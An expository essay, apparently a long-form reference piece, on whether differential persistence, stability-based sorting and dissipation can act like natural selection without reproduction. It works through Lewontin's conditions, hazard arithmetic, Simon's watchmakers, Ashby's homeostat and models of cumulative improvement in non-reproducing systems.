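# Selection without replication: how persistence, stability and dissipation might produce agentlike systems

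## Natural selection, persistence and goals

In natural selection, a population changes over generations because organisms with some traits leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit those traits. Charles Darwin set out the idea in 1859, and biologists still use it to explain why eyes, wings and immune systems look as if they were designed for a purpose. The explanation depends on reproduction, but many things that do not reproduce also differ in how long they last. Some minerals weather faster than others, some molecules break down sooner, and a whirlpool lasts only while water flows through it.

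Several biologists, chemists, physicists and philosophers think that such differences amount to a more general kind of selection, one that works without copying. They focus on persistence, meaning how long an entity or pattern lasts before something destroys it or it turns into something else. Even Richard Dawkins, who put copying at the centre of evolutionary theory in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), remarked in that book that the survival of the fittest is a special case of a wider law, the survival of the stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes the remark in its account of how copying entities could have arisen.

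### Lewontin's three conditions

Most philosophers who ask what natural selection requires start from a summary by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. He reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
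3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin argued that the population will evolve while these conditions hold. The conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it need not be genetic. They do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

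They also don't require organisms. Lewontin's best example is an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) in a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced a mutant RNA that resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With that chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 35 to one after twenty minutes.

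Reproduction is not a separate condition on the list, but the list depends on it. One cannot state the heredity condition without referring to parents and offspring. Lewontin's 1970 wording of the fitness condition is looser, since it mentions survival as well as reproduction, but his 1980 version mentions only variants that leave different numbers of offspring. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, make the dependence explicit and point out that Mark Ridley's textbook *Evolution* adds reproduction as a fourth condition.

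In 1970, the current view of life's origin was that the first complex molecules on Earth did not serve as templates for making more of themselves. Lewontin concluded that, without reproduction or heredity, natural selection among these molecules was impossible. He thought it could begin with coacervates, droplets that the biochemist Alexander Oparin had proposed as ancestors of cells, because they would grow, break down and divide at rates that depended on their composition. In this account, stability contributes to selection, but only alongside growth and division.

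In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) describes a case he calls culling. A population contains types A and B, the Bs die faster because they fight off disease less well, and nobody reproduces during the period in question. If there are 100 of each at the start, and 90 As and 60 Bs survive, the share of A rises from 50 to 60 per cent because of A's traits. This counts as a difference in fitness under the 1970 wording but not under the 1980 wording. Godfrey-Smith is inclined to treat culling as a part of natural selection that is insufficient by itself.

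The simplest mathematical model of selection does not settle the matter. If $p$ is the share of type A, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the average numbers of offspring that each type leaves, then the share of A one generation later is

$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}.$$

If survival rates of 0.9 and 0.6 replace the offspring numbers, with $p = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.6, the correct value for the culled population. Over a single step, the calculation is the same for survival and reproduction.

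### Reproduction, replicators and the value of copies

Reproduction here means the making of new entities by earlier ones of the same kind, which forms lines of parents and offspring. The philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau divides it into multiplication, in which new entities appear, and inheritance, in which an offspring comes to resemble its parent more than it resembles the rest of the population. Either can occur without the other. Zhang and Li, discussing his work, explain that ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells) take part in multiplying proteins but are not their parents.

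Replicators are a narrower category, entities whose structure is copied into new entities. Dawkins defined a replicator in 1982 as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and genes are the standard example. He listed longevity among the properties of a good replicator, meaning the longevity of its structure rather than of any particular object. A gene loses half its material every time it replicates in a dividing cell, but its structure persists through a succession of short-lived molecules.

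Natural selection does not need replicators in this strict sense, because some resemblance between parent and offspring is enough. A human child is a mixture of two parents and not a copy of either, yet human populations evolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Replication and Reproduction* gives an example in which one parent of size 0.75 has three offspring and one parent of size 1 has four. Most of the offspring differ from their parent, and the two broods average 0.85 and 0.9, so the family resemblance is faint. Average size still rises from 0.875 among the parents to about 0.879 among the offspring. It would have stayed at 0.875 if both parents had left the same number of offspring.

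Copying matters a great deal for building anything complicated. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains why, using the human eye, which required many genes to come together. Suppose a stretch of genetic material, X, has everything an eye needs except one last mutation. While X is rare, that mutation is unlikely to occur in an individual that carries it. If X helps its carriers for some other reason, they multiply, and each new carrier is another chance for the missing mutation to occur alongside X. Suppose the mutation occurs in one birth in a million. With ten carriers of X born in each generation, an eye would take about a hundred thousand generations to appear; with a million carriers, it would take about one. The process then repeats from the new starting point.

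Selection among reproducing organisms removes some variants and multiplies those that remain. The old picture of selection as a sieve, which the botanist Hugo de Vries defended in the early twentieth century, includes only the removal. Godfrey-Smith attributes selection's creative role to the multiplication. He notes that the ancient cosmologies of Empedocles and Lucretius already had variation followed by the death of the unfit, but this happened only once, at the beginning of the world, with no further rounds of variation among the survivors.

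In the culled population, type A rose from 50 to 60 per cent of the total, but its numbers fell from 100 to 90. If A were the precursor of some further improvement, there would now be fewer members in which that improvement could occur. With no births, the population shrinks towards zero, however good its best members are at surviving. For persistence to play the role of natural selection, something else has to replace copying.

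### Equilibrium, drives and dissipation

In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the physicists Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) observe that whales and phytoplankton flourish in the same ocean by such different means that it makes little sense to ask which is fitter. To a physicist, a whale is also one of very many ways to arrange a certain number of atoms, and the line that biologists draw around it is somewhat arbitrary. The physicists therefore ask whether one can say in purely physical terms how well adapted a clump of matter is to its surroundings, without first deciding where one replicator ends and another begins. Their answer, described later, uses a few ideas from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work.

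A cup of coffee left in a room cools to the temperature of the air and then stops changing noticeably. It has reached thermal equilibrium. Its molecules still move, but every change happens as often as its reverse, so there is no net flow in any direction. The room acts as a heat bath, which means it is large enough to absorb or supply heat without changing temperature itself. When a system is in equilibrium with a bath at temperature $T$, the probability that it is in a particular microscopic state with energy $U$ is proportional to $e^{-U/k_BT}$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. States with lower energy are more likely, and the system's history does not affect these probabilities.

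A drive is an outside source of work, such as an oscillating field, that keeps a system away from equilibrium. The standard example, which *A statistical mechanics framework for constructing non-equilibrium thermodynamic models* (2023) uses, is a microscopic particle in a fluid at constant temperature with an external force acting on it. One might drag a plastic bead back and forth through water with a laser. The laser does work on the bead, the bead rubs against the water, and the water carries the energy off as heat. Energy is conserved, so

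$$Q = W - \Delta E,$$

where $W$ is the work done on the bead, $\Delta E$ the change in the bead's own energy and $Q$ the heat that goes into the water. This release of absorbed work as heat into the surroundings is dissipation.

Dissipation produces entropy, which measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one sees from outside. Heat $Q$ flowing into a bath at temperature $T$ raises the bath's entropy by $Q/T$, so 300 joules released into water at 300 kelvin (about 27 °C) add one joule per kelvin. A process that has released a lot of heat is hard to undo because, once the energy has spread among a vast number of water molecules, they are very unlikely to push the bead back along the way it came. Marsland and England (2017), in *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*, derive the exact connection between entropy and irreversibility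 from the fact that the laws of mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards in time.

The chemist Ilya Prigogine showed that dissipation can maintain order as well as destroy it, and received the Nobel Prize in 1977 for this research. When someone heats a thin layer of liquid from below more and more strongly, the liquid at some point begins to circulate in a regular pattern of hexagonal cells. The cells disappear when the heating stops. Prigogine called such patterns dissipative structures. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Order from Disorder Led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (1977) contrasts them with equilibrium structures such as crystals, which can exist in isolation. A hot plate supplies heat and does no work on the liquid, but Marsland and England show how to count differences of temperature or chemical concentration as a generalized form of work. Like work, these differences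 keep the system from reaching equilibrium.

A crystal persists because little happens to it, whereas a convection cell, whose liquid is always moving, persists because energy keeps passing through it.

Prigogine's discovery did not provide a general rule for predicting which structures will form. He had proposed a candidate, the principle of minimum entropy production, and many hoped it would lead to a universal theory of systems out of equilibrium. Others soon found counterexamples, and Marsland and England describe the principle as valid only within a restricted range. Its failure is a reason for caution about proposals that driven matter tends towards a particular kind of state. The fact that a state dissipates energy does not by itself show that matter will tend to end up there.

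### What it means to describe a system by a goal

We can describe a room thermostat set to 20 °C by what its parts do. A metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit, which starts the boiler. We can also say that the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C. The goal alone lets us predict quite a few things, such as that the boiler will run longer if someone opens a window in January and less if the room fills with guests. If someone replaced the metal strip with an electronic sensor, we would have to rewrite the description of the parts, but the description by goal would still hold.

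The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for this way of predicting what things will do, which treats them as having goals and beliefs and acting sensibly on them. He was willing to apply it even to thermostats. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, the stance is justified because people make the right predictions with it. This does not mean that a thermostat feels or wants anything. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is an objective internal fact, like having a virus, with the view that it is a matter of interpretation, more like having style or talent. The same question arises for goals, but much of the literature on persistence avoids it by considering only whether describing a system as having goals is useful.

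An older account, given in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), held that purposeful behaviour requires a particular mechanism, negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct what the system does. Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict the paths of enemy aircraft. A thermostat meets the feedback requirement because the temperature of the room controls the boiler that changes it. A heater on a timer does not, because although it may warm the room to exactly 20 °C on an average day, it will do nothing different when somebody opens the window.

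A system is goal-describable, in the sense that matters for persistence, when assigning it a goal predicts its behaviour better or more briefly than listing its mechanism's responses does. Returning to the same state after a disturbance is not enough. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when someone nudges it, but "it rolls downhill and friction stops it" is just as short as saying that its goal is to be at the bottom, and predicts more. Assigning a goal to a thermostat helps only a little, because its list of responses has just two entries, on when cold and off when warm. The advantage grows with systems that reach the same result by many routes, such as a rat that can run, swim or dig its way to food, because the list of their responses would be very long.

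The thermostat also had a designer, who chose what it should do. Natural selection is the usual explanation of how organisms, which had no designer, came to behave as though they had goals. That explanation depends on reproduction at every step, so the proposals about persistence raise two questions.

Whether differential persistence without reproduction counts as natural selection is partly a disagreement about how to use the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reserves it for lineages of reproducing things, because stars may evolve but biological theory does not apply to them. Zhang and Li report that many philosophers are less strict and accept a weak or minimal natural selection, in which the frequencies of types change through differences in persistence alone. The harder dispute is whether anything short of reproduction could sustain what they call paradigmatic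 natural selection, the kind that can build something like an eye step by step.

Differential persistence can favor durable things without producing systems that can be described as having goals. A granite pebble on a beach has outlasted many softer ones without responding to anything. If persistence alone only ever leaves things like pebbles, it explains why the world contains durable things but explains little about agents. The more ambitious proposals hold that, under some conditions and in some kinds of matter, the things that last are those that respond to their surroundings in ways that keep them going.

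## Sorting by durability

Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz. When it weathers, the feldspar turns into clay but the quartz barely changes, so streams carry quartz grains to the coast, where they pile up as sand. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen (1989), in *Three Paradigms of Evolution*, called this "an example of natural selection in the nonliving world". He pointed out that the remaining grains' average resistance to weathering keeps rising, although no grain has offspring. He granted that such evolution is limited without reproduction, but he still thought the selection was real, and even creative, because it makes beaches.

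Dawkins had made the general point thirteen years earlier in *The replicators*, the chapter of *The Selfish Gene* that contains his remark about the survival of the stable. He defines a stable thing as a collection of atoms "permanent enough or common enough to deserve a name", which includes both the long-lasting Matterhorn and raindrops, which are short-lived but numerous. In his account, natural selection began among molecules that could not yet copy themselves, when stable ones lasted and unstable ones broke up.

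A quartz grain has static stability, meaning that the same object persists. A population of copying molecules can persist even though its individual members do not. In *From survivors to replicators*, the philosopher Bourrat (2013) calls entities like the grain, which can last or perish but cannot reproduce, "survivors".

### The arithmetic of lasting

The hazard of an object is the chance per unit of time that something destroys it. Suppose that a collection contains several types, that objects of type $i$ have a constant hazard $h_i$, and that no new objects arrive. The number of each type then changes at the rate

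$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = -h_iN_i.$$

Write $p_i$ for the share of type $i$ in the collection and $\bar h=\sum_i p_ih_i$ for the mean hazard. The collection as a whole shrinks at the proportional rate $\bar h$, so a type gains share if its hazard is below the mean and loses share if its hazard is above it:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i(\bar h-h_i).$$

Since each $h_i$ is constant, the mean hazard changes only because the shares do. Multiplying each change in share by $h_i$ and adding up gives

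$$\frac{d\bar h}{dt} = \sum_i h_ip_i(\bar h-h_i) = \bar h^2-\overline{h^2} = -\mathrm{Var}(h).$$

The mean hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance in hazard, the average squared distance of the hazards from their mean.

A population of 1,000 hard grains with a hazard of 0.1 per century and 1,000 soft grains with a hazard of 0.5 has a mean hazard of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04. After one century the mean should therefore be roughly 0.26, and an exact calculation gives the same figure. After ten centuries, about 368 hard grains and 7 soft ones remain. The mean hazard is then 0.107 and has almost stopped falling, because there is hardly any variance left. It can never go below 0.1, the hazard of the hard grains, because no grain becomes harder over time.

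In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher derived a theorem of the same form for breeding populations, in which selection raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variance in fitness. Mutation keeps adding variance to a breeding population, but selection among the grains uses up the variance they started with. The formula for the grains also assumes that they don't age. If wear makes them more fragile, the formula must include the average rate at which individual hazards rise, and the mean hazard can then increase even while the weakest grains are disappearing fastest.

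Most collections also gain members. If objects of one type form at a steady rate $b$ and each has hazard $h$, their number $N$ changes at the rate $b-hN$. It stops changing when losses equal arrivals, at

$$N^* = \frac{b}{h} = b\tau,$$

where $\tau=1/h$ is the mean lifetime. Abundance equals production rate times mean lifetime. A type that forms 100 times a day and lasts one day settles at 100. A type that forms once a day and lasts 1,000 days settles at 1,000, although it takes a while to get there: starting from nothing, it doesn't overtake the fragile type until about day 105.

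We see many raindrops because they form often, and we see the Matterhorn because it lasts a long time. Flegr's textbook chapter *In the course of evolution, complex structures emerge* notes that things that are common because they form often tend to be simple, while things that are common because they rarely disappear can be simple or complicated.

Sorting makes the collection more durable but does not change the objects being added to it. In the example, the collection holds 1,100 objects in the long run, and 101 of them perish each day. Its mean hazard is therefore about 0.09 per day, less than a tenth of the 0.99 for each day's new objects. The objects added a century later will be just as flimsy as those added today. Flegr regards this as the main difference from natural selection, in which long-lived parents have long-lived offspring, so new generations also become more durable.

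### Snowflakes, sex and trilobites

Flegr and his colleague Jan Toman have argued that sorting by durability shaped living things far more than most biologists suppose. In *Stability-based sorting*, Toman and Flegr (2017) list about a dozen names that earlier writers had given the process, including "ultrastability" and "survival in the existential game", and propose the one in their title. They apply the process to anything with a history, including snowflakes, stars, ideas and civilisations that have never been in contact. The entities need not descend from one another or inherit anything. Toman and Flegr treat natural selection as the special case in which entities do both, and the information for making a copy lasts.

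Toman and Flegr use a snowstorm as their example of an open system, one that new entities keep entering. Fragile flakes keep landing, so they never vanish from the snow cover. With steady snowfall, their number settles at production rate times lifetime, and only their share declines as durable flakes pile up, so Toman and Flegr are slightly off when they write that the number declines constantly. The durable flakes don't have to end up in the majority. A type that forms 10,000 times a day and lasts one day will permanently outnumber a type that forms once a day and lasts 1,000 days. The claim that the most stable entities always prevail in an open system holds if some of them are indestructible, because the number of indestructible entities then grows for as long as new ones arrive.

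A closed system has room for only so many things. Toman and Flegr give the examples of a universe with limited matter for forming stars and planets, and of religious beliefs in a society with a limited number of believers. Sorting is faster in such a system, and it can end once only indestructible things are left. Things that withstand common disturbances may also fill the available room and keep out others that would have withstood a rarer and much stronger one.

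Toman and Flegr's most ambitious claim concerns traits that are a disadvantage now but help in the long run. Natural selection tends to remove such traits, because it favours whatever leaves more offspring under present conditions. Sexual reproduction is the standard puzzle. A female who reproduces without a male produces no sons, so, other things being equal, her descendants multiply about twice as fast as those of a sexual female. But sexual populations keep a large store of genetic variants, including some that are currently harmful, and can draw on it when conditions change. Toman and Flegr argue that asexual species adapt too closely to temporary conditions, lose their variation and die out, so lineages that cannot turn asexual accumulate.

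This argument works only if sexual species cannot produce asexual mutants. Such a mutant would spread within some generations, long before the species suffered for it. Toman and Flegr accept this, and suggest that the species around today have safeguards. In mammals, some genes work only in the copy from the father and others only in the copy from the mother (genomic imprinting), so an egg is very unlikely to develop properly without sperm. The embryos of some conifers and their relatives need cell parts that come from the male. These safeguards presumably arose for other reasons or as side effects. Most species may have lacked them, and the species around today are those that happened to have them.

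This explanation is coherent and shows how a trait could survive even though natural selection constantly acts against it, but there is little evidence for it. Testing it would require knowing how often lineages with and without a safeguard have turned asexual, and how soon the asexual ones died out.

Lloyd and Gould (1993), in *Species selection on variability*, offer a rival explanation for the same facts. They start from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's idea that natural selection favours narrow adaptation at any given moment, while a reservoir of genetic variation protects a species against extinction. They treat this as selection among species, in which the number of daughter species can matter more than how long a species lasts. Among the volutes, a group of sea snails, species with narrow requirements died out more often than species with broad ones, but they also split into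 new species much faster, and today they are the only ones left. The more durable species lost, as one would expect wherever the entities can multiply.

Toman and Flegr apply the idea to parts of organisms too. Traits that change easily come and go during the history of a group, while traits that have become hard to change stay, so a group should gradually freeze. They cite counts of trilobites, extinct marine arthropods, in which the proportion of species with at least one variable body feature fell from 75 per cent in the middle Cambrian to 8 per cent in the late Cambrian. It rose to 40 per cent in the early Ordovician, then fell to zero by the middle Devonian. The long decline fits their account, but the rebound fits less well because they describe freezing as a ratchet that slips only in exceptional cases. A decline in variability could also have causes other than the sorting of traits.

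### A pattern and its causes

Toman and Flegr took the word "sorting" from the palaeontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould. In *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, Vrba and Gould (1986) use it only to describe a pattern in which some members of a collection are born or die at different rates from others. Selection is a causal process that can produce this pattern. They thought biologists could equate the two without much trouble while considering only selection among organisms. But genes and species also vary in their success, and a pattern among species may result from what happens to organisms or genes.

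In African antelopes, sorting among species results from how individual animals live. Wildebeest, hartebeest and their relatives have split into many species, while their closest relative, the impala, has hardly split at all, though the two groups contain about the same number of animals. Lieberman and Vrba (1995), in *Hierarchy Theory, Selection, and Sorting*, attribute the difference to what individual animals eat and where they live, not to an advantage that wildebeest-like species have as species. The wildebeest group are ecological specialists and impalas are generalists, and this affects how often populations become separate species.

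Lieberman and Vrba's other example is a family of marine snails, the turritellids. Species with non-drifting larvae outnumber those whose larvae drift in the plankton by two or three to one, and earlier researchers had attributed this to selection among species. A family tree based on a mitochondrial gene indicated that non-drifting larvae had evolved at least twice from drifting ones, and that changes in the opposite direction were rare or absent. Lieberman and Vrba argue that this one-way conversion is enough to produce the ratio. In the abundance formula, the surplus can come from the production rate, with no difference in lifetime. This is a general problem for arguments from durability, because abundance alone does not show that something lasts.

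Sorting can also happen by chance. If a landslide buries the north end of a beach, and that end happened to have more garnet in it, the exposed sand will contain less garnet afterwards, even though nothing about garnet makes it more likely than quartz to be buried. The loss of feldspar from weathering granite is different, because feldspar grains break down as a result of their composition. By the 1986 distinction, this loss has the kind of cause that mere sorting may lack. Lieberman and Vrba, however, define selection as an interaction between the environment and heritable characters, and the hardness of a quartz grain isn't heritable, because grains don't reproduce. They would agree with Van Valen about what happens to the sand, but not about whether to call it selection.

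Palaeontologists never quite settled where to draw the line between sorting and selection, even among species. *Stephen Jay Gould on species selection* (Lieberman and Vrba, 2005) traces three successive positions that Gould held. In the last, he counted as species selection many cases that he had earlier regarded as sorting only. He admitted in 2002 that no other subject in evolutionary theory had "so engaged and confused" him. The term "sorting" is useful because one can apply it before knowing the cause.

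### Whether "the stable lasts" is a tautology

An obvious objection to this principle is that it is empty. Stable things are things that last, so saying that they survive adds nothing. Defenders of the principle largely admit this. Dawkins wrote that the selection of stable forms "had to happen by definition". Toman and Flegr call the principle an axiom and quote the biologist Victor Shcherbakov, who described it as "the great tautology" from which everything new emerges.

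The two formulas above are also true by definition, since they follow from the hazards by algebra. They do not determine which things have low hazards or why, which can only be learned by observation. Physical Geology's *The Products of Weathering and Erosion* explains why quartz is durable. Weak acids and oxygen do not affect it, which is unusual among the common minerals of igneous rock. It is also very hard and lacks cleavage, meaning it has no planes along which it splits easily. These properties explain why quartz dominates so much of the world's sand although it makes up less than 20 per cent of the crust.

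A geologist could measure all of this in a laboratory and predict the composition of a beach without having seen one, and the prediction could turn out wrong. The prediction also depends on the surroundings, because quartz is stable only under some conditions. Hydrofluoric acid dissolves it, so on a planet where rivers ran with that acid, the beaches would consist of something else. Toman and Flegr add that where entities interact, the persistence of each depends on which others are present, which makes the outcome far from trivial.

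The charge of circularity is fair against explanations that, unlike the quartz example, don't measure durability independently. If the only evidence that a trait makes species durable is that the surviving species have it, then citing durability to explain why the trait is common adds nothing. Toman and Flegr's account of safeguards comes close to this. Imprinting has a known, testable effect on whether an embryo can develop without a father. But the claim that lineages died out because they lacked such a barrier is, so far, mostly an inference from its presence in today's lineages.

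### What a filter can keep

Sorting by durability explains why sand contains quartz and not feldspar when the source rock had both, but it doesn't explain why there was quartz to begin with. The quartz on a granite coast crystallised from molten rock long before any wave reached it, and weathering later removed the minerals around it. Sand on a coral island consists largely of broken coral and shell. Quartz would last longer, but there is no granite upstream to supply it.

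This matters far more for objects with many parts that have to fit together than it does for sand. Suppose a million new objects form each day, and each useful feature occurs independently in one object in a thousand. An object with two useful features appears about once a day. If such objects last 1,000 days, about 1,000 of them exist at any time. An object with five useful features appears about once in a billion days, or 2.7 million years. If it also lasts 1,000 days, the chance of finding one on a given day is about one in a million. The thousand objects with two features don't improve these odds, because new objects don't start from them.

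Toman and Flegr also think that sorting can account for traits that take one or two changes, but not a long chain of them, and that an eye with a lens is very unlikely to have arisen this way. Bourrat, whose simulations begin with populations of survivors, agrees that complex adaptations are nearly impossible in such populations, but notes that luck or an enormous population could in principle produce one. Dawkins compared trying to produce complex things this way to shaking atoms in a cocktail shaker. Shaking might produce a molecule of a few dozen atoms, but a human being has more than $10^{27}$, and the age of the universe would not be nearly long enough to produce one. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) he returned to the example of a beach, where waves arrange pebbles by size without any purpose. He called this single-step selection because the waves sort the pebbles once and for all.

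A filter can still keep something intricate if the process that supplies it is rich enough. Flegr uses the example of the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid of black and white squares. A white square with exactly three black neighbours turns black, and a black square with fewer than two or more than three turns white. From a random start, most of the initial clutter disappears and a few kinds of pattern remain. Some of these, called "spaceships", travel across the grid. The simplest returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal, until it hits something. Its persistence explains why spaceships remain after a thousand steps when most other shapes are gone. But the spaceship is possible only because of the rules, and it never gets better at travelling.

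In the calculation with five features, every new object starts from scratch, as snowflakes and grains of sand do. But an object that lasts can also change during its lifetime, and if it keeps each improvement until the next comes along, the odds are much better.

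## How improvements can accumulate without copying

Almost everyone accepts that durable things outlast fragile ones, but people disagree about whether this can ever produce adaptations. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), the philosopher Samir Okasha granted that atoms differ in their chances of decaying and buildings in their chances of being demolished. But he wrote that selection among things that do not reproduce "is not very interesting and will not lead to adaptations". In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith gave the reason that applies to the culled population, which is that a useful trait cannot become more numerous without births.

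That argument is conclusive for grains of quartz, which never improve, but less so for things that gain parts or change how they work while they last.

### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker has to put down his work, and Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds 100 subassemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins them in groups of ten to make 10 larger units, and then joins those into a watch. This gives him 111 jobs of ten steps each, and an interruption undoes only the job he is working on.

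Let $p$ be the chance of an interruption while adding any one part, and $T_n$ the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of $n$ parts. The watchmaker first has to reach $n-1$ parts, which takes $T_{n-1}$ steps on average, and then take one more step. With probability $p$ the phone rings during that step and he starts again from nothing:

$$T_n = T_{n-1} + 1 + pT_n.$$

Since $T_0=0$, the solution is

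$$T_n = \frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per subassembly and about 1,170 per watch, so he is roughly 2,000 times faster. Simon estimated 4,000 because he counted about five steps for each of Hora's attempts. That is the average loss when the phone interrupts an attempt, but nine attempts in ten succeed and take the full ten steps.

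Simon warned against taking the number seriously. He concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms exist along the way. It also depends on how often partly built forms fall apart. If the phone never rang, Tempus would be slightly faster, taking 1,000 steps to Hora's 1,110. Hora's method is faster only if the phone rings more than about once in 5,000 steps.

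Nothing in the parable reproduces. In Simon's chemical version, parts drift into a small volume and drift out again unless they have already formed something stable. Matter does consist of stable parts made of smaller stable parts. Simon observed that even a gas is a random distribution of molecules rather than elementary particles.

But Hora designed his subassemblies to fit together. In a chemical mixture, a cluster of ten atoms that holds together need not fit any other cluster, and the most stable clusters may be the least useful because they don't react with anything. The parable shows how to avoid the very long time that assembly from scratch would take, provided that suitable intermediates exist. It doesn't explain why they would exist, or why the finished object would do anything as specific as telling the time.

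### A single system that keeps its changes

*Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) describes the "homeostat", a machine that the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s from four bomb navigation devices left over from the Second World War. The machine had to keep four variables within a set range. When they left the range, it kept rewiring its connections at random until it reached a wiring that held them steady. A large enough shock from outside started the search again. Ashby called the principle ultrastability and hoped it would explain how nervous systems regulate themselves.

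Unlike a sieve, the homeostat ends up with an arrangement that suits its surroundings, even though it is a single object with no rivals or offspring. But it cannot build on partial success because it picks each new wiring at random, and adding units made the search longer.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, the computer scientist Rudy Arthur (2026) calculates how much faster a search becomes when partial successes are kept. Adapting an example from Dawkins, he considers a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, which opens on the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about $10^{25}$ years to find the phrase. If each wheel locks when it shows the right letter, the phrase appears in about a minute and a half. Even if the wheels can only lock in a fixed order, it takes about ten minutes.

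Making more guesses helps little if a random search doesn't keep partial progress. A billion random guesses can be expected to find a phrase of about six letters, and a billion people making a billion guesses each would find a phrase of only about twelve letters.

Arthur proposes three conditions for cumulative selection, to replace Lewontin's:

1. The features of a system vary randomly over time.
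2. Some states of the system last longer than others.
3. The variation is slow enough for the system to keep its gains.

The third condition takes the place of heredity, and it has a large effect. If a correct wheel is as likely to slip as a wrong one is to become correct, each wheel is correct half the time, and all 23 are correct about one moment in 8.4 million. If slipping is a hundred times less likely than correction, the whole phrase is correct about 80 per cent of the time.

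The shorter search also depends on the second condition, that each partial phrase lasts longer than the one before, even though the lock is still shut. If only the complete phrase affected the wheels, the search would again take $10^{25}$ years. Whether partial solutions in real systems last longer as they become more complete is a separate question for each system.

Arthur's main biological example, which comes from the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard, is Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah. Pando is a single organism that covers about 40 hectares and has many trunks growing from one root system. Trunks in good soil, or out of reach of grazing animals, last longer than others, and new trunks come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones. The grove therefore thickens where conditions are good. If new trunks could come up anywhere, they would reach the good places only by luck, and the gains would not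 build up.

Pando as a whole has not reproduced in this story, but its trunks nearly do. They differ in location, location affects how long they survive, and new trunks resemble existing ones in location because they grow nearby. These facts meet Lewontin's conditions, and Arthur notes that virtually the same argument applies to any species that reproduces asexually. A single organism can improve in this way, but only through something very like reproduction among its parts.

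Training an artificial neural network, another of Arthur's examples, involves no copying at any level. It adjusts the parameters of a single network in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The steps shrink as the errors do, so good settings last longer than bad ones, and the network can become very capable. But the training program calculates from the errors which way to move each parameter, whereas a wheel on the lock spins without guidance. Somebody also decided what would count as an error. The example shows that a single object can accumulate improvements without reproducing, but not that blind variation and durability are enough to produce them.

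### Survivors that improve

In 2014 the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle described a collection of individuals that never reproduce or compete and could in principle live forever. Any of them may die by accident, but some acquire by chance a trait that makes this less likely. These tend to last longer, which gives them more time to acquire another such trait. Arthur points out that if the individuals could not change, Doolittle's model would be only a sieve, like Van Valen's beach.

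Suppose 10,000 individuals each start with a hazard of 1 per unit of time. Each gains improvements at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and every improvement halves its hazard. An individual with hazard $h$ gains its next improvement before it perishes with probability $0.1/(0.1+h)$.

| Improvements | Hazard | Individuals that get this far | Chance of gaining another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9% |
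| 1 | 0.5 | 909 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 152 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 43 | 44% |

About 43 individuals gain three improvements. If improvements had no effect on the hazard, the chance of gaining each one would stay at one in eleven, and only seven or eight individuals would gain three. The rest of the 43 gain their third because the earlier ones protected them. The chance of gaining another improvement keeps rising, and in this idealised model about seven of the original 10,000 improve so quickly that they never perish.

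If the same individuals can reproduce, so that a copy of a randomly chosen member replaces each one that perishes, the shares of the different types change exactly as before, apart from chance, but the population no longer shrinks. After ten units of time, about 42 of the non-reproducing individuals are left, with between two and three improvements each on average, and together they gain about four more improvements per unit of time. The reproducing population has the same mix of types but still has 10,000 members, so it gains about 1,000 improvements per unit of time.

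The contrast is far greater when improvements are rare. At a rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the chance that any of 10,000 non-reproducing individuals ever gains three improvements is about one in 12 million. The reproducing population would probably have all three within a few hundred units of time, because each improvement can spread to nearly everyone before the next one arrives. Survival alone builds up improvements only if they arrive almost as fast as individuals perish, so Okasha and Godfrey-Smith were right about most realistic cases, though wrong to rule out accumulation altogether.

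The example's assumption that every change is an improvement is also optimistic. If nine fatal changes occurred for every improvement, only two or three of the 10,000 would gain three improvements, and those improvements could not bring their total hazard below 0.9.

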